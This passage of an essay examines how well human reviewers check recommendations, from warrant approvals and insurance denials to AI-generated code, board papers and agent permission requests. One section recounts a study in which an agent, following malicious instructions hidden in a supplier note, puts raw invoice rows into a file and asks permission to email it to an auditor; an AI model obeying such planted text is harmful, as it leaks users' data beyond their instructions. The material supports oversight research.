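At an ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, the median approved affidavit, at 979 words, takes about four minutes to read, which is over a minute longer than the median approval took. But only about half of a typical affidavit sets out facts. That part has a median length of 465 words and takes about two minutes to read, so a judge who went straight to the facts could have read them and still had some time to think.

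The fastest tenth of approvals, which took 57 seconds or less, are much harder to defend. An ordinary reader covers 226 words in that time, and the shortest affidavit in the collection has 279. Some of these approvals were for resubmissions, or for one of several nearly identical requests about a group of suspects, which a judge can reasonably read faster. But repetition does not explain why approvals were fast overall. When the researchers removed affidavits that closely matched another one, the median approval time fell slightly, to 2 minutes 38 seconds.

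The paper's most striking claim is that judges spent no longer on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, which the researchers call "effectively zero". That probably overstates the problem. A few approvals stayed open for many hours, and outliers like these can swamp a correlation. The paper's own medians for different types of crime look quite different:

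| Type of case | Median affidavit (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The last column divides the second by the third. The result is rough because the median affidavit and the median time do not belong to the same warrant. The table also leaves out a drug category with only 31 cases. Still, judges typically spent longer on the kinds of case with longer affidavits, and a fast reader could have read the affidavits in the time they took. The researchers also found a statistically significant link between affidavit length and review time after controlling for other factors.

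Utah's courts reject the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said they had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that their own data put the average review at about 12 minutes. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes because a small number of very long reviews raises the mean. In the researchers' data, the mean was 9 minutes even after they removed 17 extreme cases. The median better reflects how long a typical review took, but it doesn't show whether the underlying records are accurate.

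Nobody knows how many of the approvals were wrong. The researchers read a random sample and found some clear failures, but they had no independent verdict on all 33,000 applications, so they could not test whether the quick approvals were worse than the slow ones. Denials took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, much longer than approvals. Some of the additional time may come after the decision, because a judge who denies a warrant has to give a reason before the recorded time ends. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that judges who look harder find more to object to.

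### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per denial, enough time to read about five words at 240 words a minute. That average covers claims denied in batches, so a doctor did not necessarily look at each claim for that long. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," which is a fifth of a second per patient. In ten seconds, a doctor might confirm that a familiar rule applies to a batch, but could not consider fifty patients.

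In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. The patients call the process "superficial rubber-stamping". The two sides disagree partly about how much reading the decision required. A doctor who knows a policy well can match two codes against it in seconds, but needs minutes to read a patient's records.

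The judge in the patients' lawsuit dismissed their main claim for benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of fiduciary duty under federal benefits law and one under California's unfair competition law. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed another plaintiff and left two. By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' proposed *Order to Extend Deadlines*. That filing gave the patients until October 29, 2026 to ask the judge to let them sue on behalf of a wider class. The last brief on that question was due in March 2027, and other motions were due by May 17. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut is using many of the same documents and witnesses.

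### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The Utah and Cigna records show how fast people sign off, but not whether slower reviewers catch more errors. Testing that requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, so for *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves.

The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious error, which made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The researchers had warned them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

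Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round of tasks and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had done. The defects varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The paper doesn't report how often participants spoiled code that was already correct, so these rates don't measure how well they could tell defective code from correct code.

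Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. In a statistical model that allowed for the round, the task's position in the session and repeated measurements of the same person, spending longer on a task was associated with higher odds of success (odds ratio 5.32, 95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35). The paper does not state how much additional time the ratio refers to, which makes it hard to apply. Multiplying the odds at the overall success rate of 39% by 5.32 would raise the rate to 78%, and the ends of the interval would give 62% and 88%.

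Participants spent roughly four of the five additional minutes not typing. On average, they weren't typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect and 43% when they didn't. Multiplying those shares by the average durations gives about 6.7 minutes without typing in the successful reviews and 2.5 in the others. The rate of keystrokes, the number of deletions and the distance the cursor travelled did not distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones. Software that measures engagement by typing and mouse movement would not have counted the time without typing, which may have been the most useful part of the review.

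Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling failures from successes. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first-round results barely helped, as average confidence in the second round was 3.94 after a failure and 4.22 after a success.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing reviews by the same person. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend longer or run the code more often than others. But when someone rated a review as more thorough than their own average, they had usually spent longer on it and run the code more often. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. Ten rated the successful review higher,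 four rated the two equally and one rated it lower. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding and fixing a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

The researchers also tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses. Successful reviews averaged 147 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per minute, against 167 for failed ones. But among the 16 people who had both a success and a failure, successful reviews had more. In the statistical model, the odds ratio for fixations was 1.67, with an interval from 0.87 to 3.22, so there may be no link. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably distinguish successful reviews either. They mostly showed people calming down as the session went on.

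An obvious failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after an obvious error, at 39% and 40%. If alertness does fade this quickly, it will rarely help people supervising a reliable system, because the next recommendation after a mistake will usually be a good one.

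### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to see how far each review had got. The 43 failures divide up like this:

| What went wrong | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
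| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. With the billing program, for example, entering a charge and an equal refund for the same customer would have exposed the error at once, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily have exposed it, and a participant who spent an hour rerunning the example would have learned nothing more.

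The improvement in the second round suggests the same conclusion. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum about 91% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54% of second-round reviews, up from 31% in the first. Their checks also seemed to become better targeted, although that could be chance.

Participants had to repair the code to succeed, whereas an approver only has to reject a bad recommendation. By the approver's standard, the four people in the last row of the table succeeded, because they recognised the defect even though they couldn't fix it.

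### Longer because they found something

Finding an error makes a review longer, so the difference between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes doesn't necessarily show that taking longer helps people find errors. Someone who notices that refunds are missing has to work out why, change the code or ask the agent to change it, and test the new version before moving on to the next task.

This effect could in principle explain the whole difference. Suppose every participant reviewed the code for 5.8 minutes, and those who spotted the defect then took five more minutes to repair it. The averages would be exactly the same, even though reviewing for longer hadn't helped anyone find the defect. The paper's task times include repairs, so they can't rule this out.

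Neither the typing data nor the differences between tasks settle the matter. Four minutes without typing could be four minutes of careful reading, but participants could also have the agent make the repair, and they might not type while they waited. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes, while participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which nearly everyone failed. Across the six tasks, longer average times went with slightly *lower* success (a correlation of about −0.4, which means little with six points). That counts against any simple rule that a ten-minute review is good and a six-minute one is bad. The billing task also had the most repairs despite taking the least time, which counts against repairs being the whole explanation. But some tasks may simply be quicker than others.

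Suspicion could also explain the pattern. A person who feels uneasy about some code will probably slow down and test it more thoroughly. The extra time would then result from the unease, so making an unworried reviewer wait would not make them suspicious.

The experiment's timestamped logs could help separate these explanations. Researchers could compare how long participants worked before they first recognised the defect with how long the others worked before giving up. The tasks with obvious errors could also give a rough estimate of repair time, since participants learned of those errors as soon as they ran the checks.

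The answer matters even to an auditor who only wants to predict good reviews, not explain them. An auditor normally looks at approvals, where the reviewer found nothing worth stopping. If repairs make reviews long, a careful review of a correct recommendation will be fairly short. An auditor who took 10.8 minutes as the mark of care would then fault careful reviewers whose cases had nothing wrong with them. It would be fairer to compare approvals only with other approvals of similar files.

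### Changing the time available

The best way to test whether more time itself improves a review is to vary the time for reasons unrelated to the case. The US patent office does something close to this, because it gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that allowance when it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents seemed to be of below-average quality.

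This compares the same examiners under different time allowances, so careful people choosing to work slowly can't explain the result. Repairs can't explain it either, because the office set the allowance before the examiner found anything. Promotion does bring other changes, such as more experience and less supervision, which may affect how readily an examiner grants a patent. Even so, this is better evidence than the programming experiment that time matters. Examiners have to search earlier inventions for grounds to refuse an application, and losing hours would plausibly hurt that search.

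People who use AI describe a similar effect of time pressure. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users. One said of working in a rush, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done". Others said they checked less when little was at stake. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many errors rushing let through.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, one of which made them wait for it to appear. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Because the main comparison combines all three, it doesn't show how much the wait contributed. The wait also came before the suggestion, when people could still work on the problem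 alone. A delay between reading a recommendation and being allowed to approve it may reduce over-reliance much less.

Spending more time on a review can also do little to improve accuracy. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants saw an AI's verdict, sometimes with a written explanation. The explanation raised average time per judgment from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds among the tutors and from 6.9 to 11.9 seconds in the other group. Accuracy went from 70.3% to 72.6% among the tutors and from 74.2% to 74.8% in the other group, but the researchers found no significant effect of explanations. People presumably spent most of the extra time reading the explanation, and persuasive text can slow readers down without making them more critical.

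Patent examiners with fewer hours search less for contrary evidence, whereas the participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment got a few more seconds to read the AI's case for its own answer. So time probably helps people catch errors, but only when they spend it on something that could show the recommendation is wrong, and a log of minutes doesn't record how they spent it.

### When a minimum becomes a target

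Setting a minimum review time, such as ten minutes in response to the gap between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes, can add many hours of work. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 denials, at 1.2 seconds each. At one minute each, the denials would have taken 5,000 hours.

Reviewers can also meet a minimum review time without reviewing anything. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and a reviewer waiting for an approval button to unlock could do the same. Ten minutes spent this way would be recorded the same as ten minutes of careful reading. Conscientious reviewers would have to wait for the minimum time to pass on simple cases, which leaves them less time for difficult ones.

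Requiring a minimum review time of ten minutes deprives auditors of evidence, as making any marker compulsory does. Without the rule, a 40-second approval of a long file would expose a reviewer who was rubber-stamping. With the rule, the same reviewer approves the file after ten minutes and five seconds. The main remaining sign would be a cluster of approvals just above the minimum. That would suggest reviewers were watching the clock, although some of them may have read the file first and then waited.

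A fixed minimum also doesn't account for the length of the file. Ten minutes is too short to read 6,000 words at an ordinary speed and far too long for 300. An organisation would do better to calculate a minimum for each file, assuming a fast reading speed, and have a second person reopen approvals made in less time. Reviewers will eventually learn about that check too, and some will leave long files open for longer. But matching the delay to each file's length takes more effort than waiting for a button to unlock, and honest reviewers with short files don't have to wait.

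## Materials the reviewer read and checked

A reviewer who has "reviewed the materials" may have done very little. A bank employee who approves loans recommended by an AI might receive a file containing the recommendation, the applicant's payslips and the bank's lending rules. The bank *supplies* the payslips by attaching them to the file. The employee may then *open* them, *understand* them, or *use them to test the recommendation*, for example by comparing the pay they show with the income the AI reported.

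Most systems record which documents they attached, and many record which ones the employee opened. These records are the easiest to get, but they cover the steps that matter least. There is no record of whether the employee understood a document unless somebody asks them about it, or of whether they tested it unless they note what they compared and what they found.

Sometimes a quick read is enough, because the reviewer already knows the fact that would expose the error. In the early 1990s an English judge considered the case of a company director who had signed an insurance form without reading it. His broker had filled in the form and wrongly answered "no" when asked whether his client had ever been a director of a company that went into liquidation. The insurer could therefore refuse to pay when a fire destroyed £174,000 of stock. The director could have checked that answer in seconds,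 and at least as well as any expert.

### Reading and understanding the accounts

Centro, an Australian property group, made a much larger mistake in its 2007 annual reports. According to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2011), Centro listed about $1.5 billion of current debt, which falls due within a year, as non-current. It also left out its guarantees of about US$1.75 billion in short-term debt owed by an associated company. Investors reading the accounts would have thought that Centro had much longer to find the money than it did.

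The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011) established that directors must read and understand the financial statements they approve. Managers had prepared the accounts and auditors had passed them, but the court still held the directors responsible for approving them. Mondaq's *The Centro decision* lists those found in breach of their duties as the chief executive, the finance chief, the chairman and five other non-executive directors (those who don't also manage the company). In a passage that Bell quotes, Justice John Middleton accepted that directors can leave bookkeeping to others, but said each of them must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information available, understand it and make further enquiries where the accounts call for them.

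Middleton did not expect the directors to redo the audit. They knew, or should have known, about the debts that the accounts misreported. A director who understood the word "non-current" could have compared the debts under that heading with what he knew about Centro's loans. Checking the arithmetic would not have helped, because putting a debt under the wrong heading does not change the total.

### A merger agreement with parts missing

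Reviewers can't check material they haven't received. In January 2022, the directors of the video-game company Activision Blizzard approved its sale to Microsoft for $68.7 billion. The draft merger agreement they voted on lacked the disclosure letter, which lists exceptions to the seller's promises in the contract, and the charter of the company that would survive the merger. It also didn't settle whether Activision could pay dividends while the deal was pending, which the board left to a committee.

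A shareholder sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. Delaware's merger statute requires a board to approve the agreement, and the court held that this means at least an "essentially complete" version of it. This alarmed many lawyers, because boards often vote while the two sides are still settling details. The legislature changed the law within months. Since August 2024 a board has been able to approve an agreement in "substantially final form", and disclosure letters don't normally count as part of the agreement. According to the legislature's explanation of the bill, a document is substantially final if all the material terms are either in the document or in other information the board has.

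Neither rule requires directors to have read the agreement. A board could receive a complete contract, leave it unopened and still meet the *Activision* standard, though it might breach its duty of care. The ruling helps answer the narrower question of whether the approver was given the version that later took effect. An AI recommendation can also change after a person approves it, in which case the sign-off covers only the earlier version.

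### Board packs too long to read

In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided in March 2026, the problem was too much written material. Star Entertainment, an Australian casino company, had done billions of dollars of business with Suncity, a Macau-based firm that brought in high-spending gamblers. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, argued that Star's directors and executives had paid too little attention to the risk of money laundering.

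The directors replied that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting. Some critical papers had arrived only minutes before a meeting began. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that Justice Michael Lee criticised the directors' argument. Relying on *Healey*, he said that a board can and must control the information it receives, so directors cannot use its volume as an excuse.

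Lee was sympathetic about the reading itself. At 240 words a minute, a 400-page pack with 300 words on each page would take more than eight hours to read. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports his view that directors cope by reading what looks central, scanning what might matter and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. The managers who prepare the pack are tempted to put everything in. *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*, a commentary from the law firm Corrs, reports that Lee compared such a pack to an insurance policy for its preparers, because if something goes wrong they can point to the page where they mentioned it.

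Mondaq's *Star decision* reports that references buried in the appendices of board packs did not count as sufficient disclosure. Lee found that Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and its chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties. *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court fined Bekier $700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin $400,000 and disqualified her for seven.

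But Lee cleared all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* records that the regulator chose not to appeal. Corrs attributes the result partly to a tension in the regulator's case. ASIC argued both that the executives had kept critical information from the board and that the board should have noticed it was missing. Australian law, like Delaware's, lets directors trust managers until they have reason for suspicion. However, Lee rejected the directors' claim that continuing to deal with Suncity had been a business judgment, because the minutes recorded no such decision.

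The board papers mostly described a working compliance programme, so a director who read and understood every page might still have approved of how Star was handling the risk. The verdict settles whether the directors met their legal duty, but thorough reading is weak evidence of independent judgment when the people seeking approval also choose what goes into the file. A reviewer of AI recommendations has the same problem if the AI selects the documents.

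Lee thought "principled and transparent" use of AI could relieve some of the overload. He wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI instead of ignoring directors' private use of it, and he said that directors must still understand for themselves what managers provide. The outcome of the case didn't depend on whether anyone had used AI, so these remarks don't bind other judges. Sharry and colleagues suggest that directors could use AI to find anomalies in financial reports and to develop questions for the meeting. That seems safer than reading an AI's summary instead of the pack, because a director who asks an AI to find anything in the appendices that contradicts the covering paper can check the result against the page itself.

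### Five patterns in a log of clicks

Software can record far more than which documents a person opened. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste while 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Participants had 15 minutes for each task:

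- Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. Participants did one ranking with the chatbot and one without it. Experts put a box of matches last on the moon, where nothing burns without air, but the chatbot put it third.
- Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts.
- Plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot supplied 20 checkable errors, including wrong admission prices and attractions that weren't in the city.

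The researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors if anyone questioned them. They then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to group windows with similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups that came from people with unusually high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

| Behaviour | Task | People with high over-reliance | People with low over-reliance |
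|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph, with no editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading at the start | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Only scrolled through the task page, with occasional pauses |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked a series of items alone |
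| Moving around the page | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small edits at precise points |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then typed and revised a question to the chatbot | Pattern absent |

The table is a good source of ideas about what to log, but an auditor can't use it to decide how much weight to give each one. The paper reports no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much more often heavy copiers accepted wrong answers than light copiers did. The researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

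The over-reliance score also makes the copying result less impressive. In the summary and trip tasks, a participant's score was the share of the planted errors that ended up in their answer, and the errors got there by pasting. Somebody who pasted every paragraph would score high, while somebody who ignored the chatbot and wrote four vague sentences would score low without noticing any errors. The score partly measures how much of the chatbot's text people used, but for sign-off it matters whether they used the right parts and left out the wrong ones.

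The statistics may be less reliable than they look. Of 54 groups that passed the researchers' quality tests, 18 had significantly high or low over-reliance. Chance alone would produce about three at the usual 5% threshold if the significance tests were sound. But the windows start one second apart, so each participant contributes hundreds of nearly identical windows with the same score. Treating them as separate observations would make many accidental differences look significant, and the paper doesn't describe any correction for this.

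Because each person has one score per task, the patterns also separate careful people from careless ones and give no within-person comparison.

Reading the task first is the most promising of the five because the researchers never found it among people with high over-reliance. In the trip task, it happened about 16 seconds in, probably too early for the chatbot to have influenced anyone. In the summary task, some of this reading happened about 17 seconds in, but some happened nearly three minutes in, when participants might already have seen the chatbot's answer. One participant with low over-reliance reported having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot. Reading the task first would still be easy to fake by scrolling up and down.

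Most surprisingly, hesitation went with high over-reliance, although the pattern covers only nine participants. An auditor who saw that a reviewer had stopped, thought and questioned the AI would probably take it as evidence of independent judgment. One participant asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which was the right objection. Another described disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me".

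### Looking without seeing

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could confirm each diagnosis by opening certain readings, so the researchers could compare the readings each person opened with the ones they needed. Participants generally opened too few. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

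A log of opened documents doesn't show whether the reviewer took them in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people sometimes followed wrong advice even after opening the readings that contradicted it. Some saw the contradiction and explained it away. Others looked at the readings without taking them in, which the researchers called a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

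Eye-tracking has shown professionals doing the same thing without automated advice. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though most of them had looked straight at it. They were searching for nodules, so they hardly deserve blame. But eye-tracking data can't prove that an expert noticed something, and a record that they opened a file is even weaker evidence.

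The people who asked the chatbot about air on the moon noticed the contradiction and were then talked out of it. Some of the programmers in the coding-agent study had the decisive evidence on their screens and misread it. These failures need different remedies. A prompt to open the payslip might help a loan officer who would otherwise skip it, but it won't help one who looks at the wrong line, or one who reads the right line and assumes that the applicant must have had a pay rise since.

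An auditor using a log of opened documents can identify only the reviewer who never opened the payslip. The other two reviewers opened it but didn't check it properly, and their log entries look the same as those of someone who did.

### Checks that can fail

A check is *diagnostic* if a wrong recommendation would change its result. A check that would pass either way takes time and produces a record but gives the reviewer no reason to be more confident.

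Suppose a loan applicant earns £2,400 a month, but the AI misreads the payslip as £4,200. Repayments would be £1,050 a month, and the bank limits them to 30% of income. The AI reports that they would take 25% and recommends approval. The employee rereads the figures carefully but doesn't notice the error, because £1,050 is 25% of £4,200 and that is below the limit. The employee then opens the payslip, compares the two incomes and finds that repayments would take 44% of the applicant's pay.

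The payslip doesn't expose every error, though. Each check in this table can reveal some mistakes and will miss others:

| Check | AI misread the payslip | AI miscalculated the percentage | AI used an old limit | Applicant forged the payslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the AI's figures | No | No | No | No |
| Redo the calculation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Compare the income with the payslip | Yes | No | No | No |
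| Look up the current lending rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ask the employer what the applicant earns | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An employee who does only the first two checks on every file will look diligent but miss every misread payslip. Whether a check is worth the time depends on how the AI tends to go wrong and how much harm each error does. If the AI almost never miscalculates but often misreads scans, redoing the sums is a waste of effort.

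A diagnostic check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the AI misreads the income in 50 of every 1,000 files. A reviewer who only skims the AI's figures passes all 1,000, so the chance that a passed file contains a misread income is still 5%. Suppose instead that comparing incomes catches 45 of the 50 errors and raises a false alarm on 19 of the 950 correct files, perhaps because of overtime. Then only 5 of the 936 files that pass contain the error, or about 0.5%, while 45 of the 64 that fail do, or about 70%.

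The evidence also has to come from a source that is independent of the error. If the bank's system shows the employee a "payslip summary" produced by the same AI, opening it will confirm the £4,200. The chatbot on the moon task is an extreme case. It was instructed to defend the wrong ranking, so asking it to justify the matches could not expose the mistake. Ordinary chatbots sometimes correct themselves when questioned, but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that they also abandon correct answers when a user challenges them, so a changed answer is weak evidence too. In the Copenhagen task, by contrast, participants could look up an admission price with a search engine, and the result did not depend on what the chatbot had said.

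An organisation can design the record to capture the comparison itself. Before showing the AI's figure, the loan system could ask the employee to type in the monthly income from the payslip, then flag any mismatch. An employee who might otherwise look at the payslip without taking it in would have to find the number, and one inclined to explain away a difference would at least have to do so openly. The log would show "£2,400 entered, £4,200 reported", which is much better evidence than "payslip opened, 14 seconds". This step takes some time on every file and tests only the income. It also stops working if the AI's figure is visible elsewhere on the screen, because a hurried employee will copy it.

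### Approving a command without seeing its effect

AI agents that can send emails, edit files and make purchases often ask the user's permission before an important step. The request usually describes the step and little else, so the user may be unable to run a diagnostic check.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note with malicious instructions hidden in it and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user did ask for a report to go to the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows the agent put there several steps earlier.

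To see what would help, the researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23.4 seconds |
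| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, and for many of those, nothing on the screen could have revealed the problem. People who had the full log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Every fact they needed was on the screen, but they had to connect a line about copying invoice rows with a request several steps later. The published results don't separate people who missed the line from those who read it and didn't see why it mattered.

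The last screen made that connection for them. In the invoice example, it would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not point out that this broke the rules, so the user still had to compare the effect with the original instruction. People approved fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with the log and decided about five seconds faster. After statistical adjustment, the reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers had not preregistered their analysis, and each screen had only 20 users.

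People would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in real use, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay suspicious.

The design also ties the approval to the exact file and recipient on the screen, and checks again if either changes afterwards. This deals with the *Activision* problem, in which someone approves one version and another takes effect.

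A statement of consequences is only as accurate as the system that produces it. Hossain and colleagues generate theirs from a monitor that records what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the user sees a clear, reassuring statement that omits the violation. The statement may also be too short to explain a complicated history. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the combined statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

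The invoices were simpler to check. A user who opened report.csv before approving the email would have found rows of invoices where there should have been a few totals.

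## Explanations and summaries written by the AI

Many AI systems give a reason with each recommendation, and AI agents usually add a summary of what they did. Stated reasons can help expose errors, because they can supply the kind of information that Trans Union's directors never asked Romans for. If a loan system gives the applicant's income of £4,200 a month as its reason for recommending approval, the reviewer knows to check that figure against the payslip.

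The argument against relying on an AI's stated reasons is that they come from the system under review. An AI that misreads a loan applicant's payslip will then write a fluent paragraph saying the applicant can comfortably make the repayments. A language model can also write a plausible argument for almost any answer, and that argument may have little to do with how the system reached the answer.

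An explanation is informative only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer finds its explanation convincing for 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the reviewer should be 90.5% sure that the recommendation is right, which is hardly more than before, but they may feel much surer.

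Even a truthful explanation can mislead. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people clues about which of two possibilities was true and told them how informative each clue was. Some details were accurate but irrelevant, yet they often moved people towards treating the two possibilities as equally likely, most often when the details appeared as clues in a story. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a reviewer with good reason to be suspicious could become less so after reading a few true but irrelevant sentences.

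### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed comparison of different kinds of explanation. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from a second AI. This assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

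The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 72 people, and one group worked without it. The results below cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about 60% of the time on these sentences, less often than the people it was helping.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
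|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| All of that plus the confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

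Only the quotations helped people when the assistant was right without hurting them when it was wrong. People who worked alone reached the same verdict as the assistant on roughly 71% of the sentences it got right and 38% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. With the quotations, the gap grew to 43 points. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the assistant was right, but also led them to repeat more of its mistakes, even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that its contents could be misleading.

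The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. People who saw only the quotations also had no answer from the assistant to defer to. The physicians described earlier did see the model's answer, which may explain why citations misled them.

The benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues ran the task again with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone. An organisation that tests an explanation on new reviewers therefore can't assume it will still help them once they have more practice.

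### More persuasion, no more accuracy

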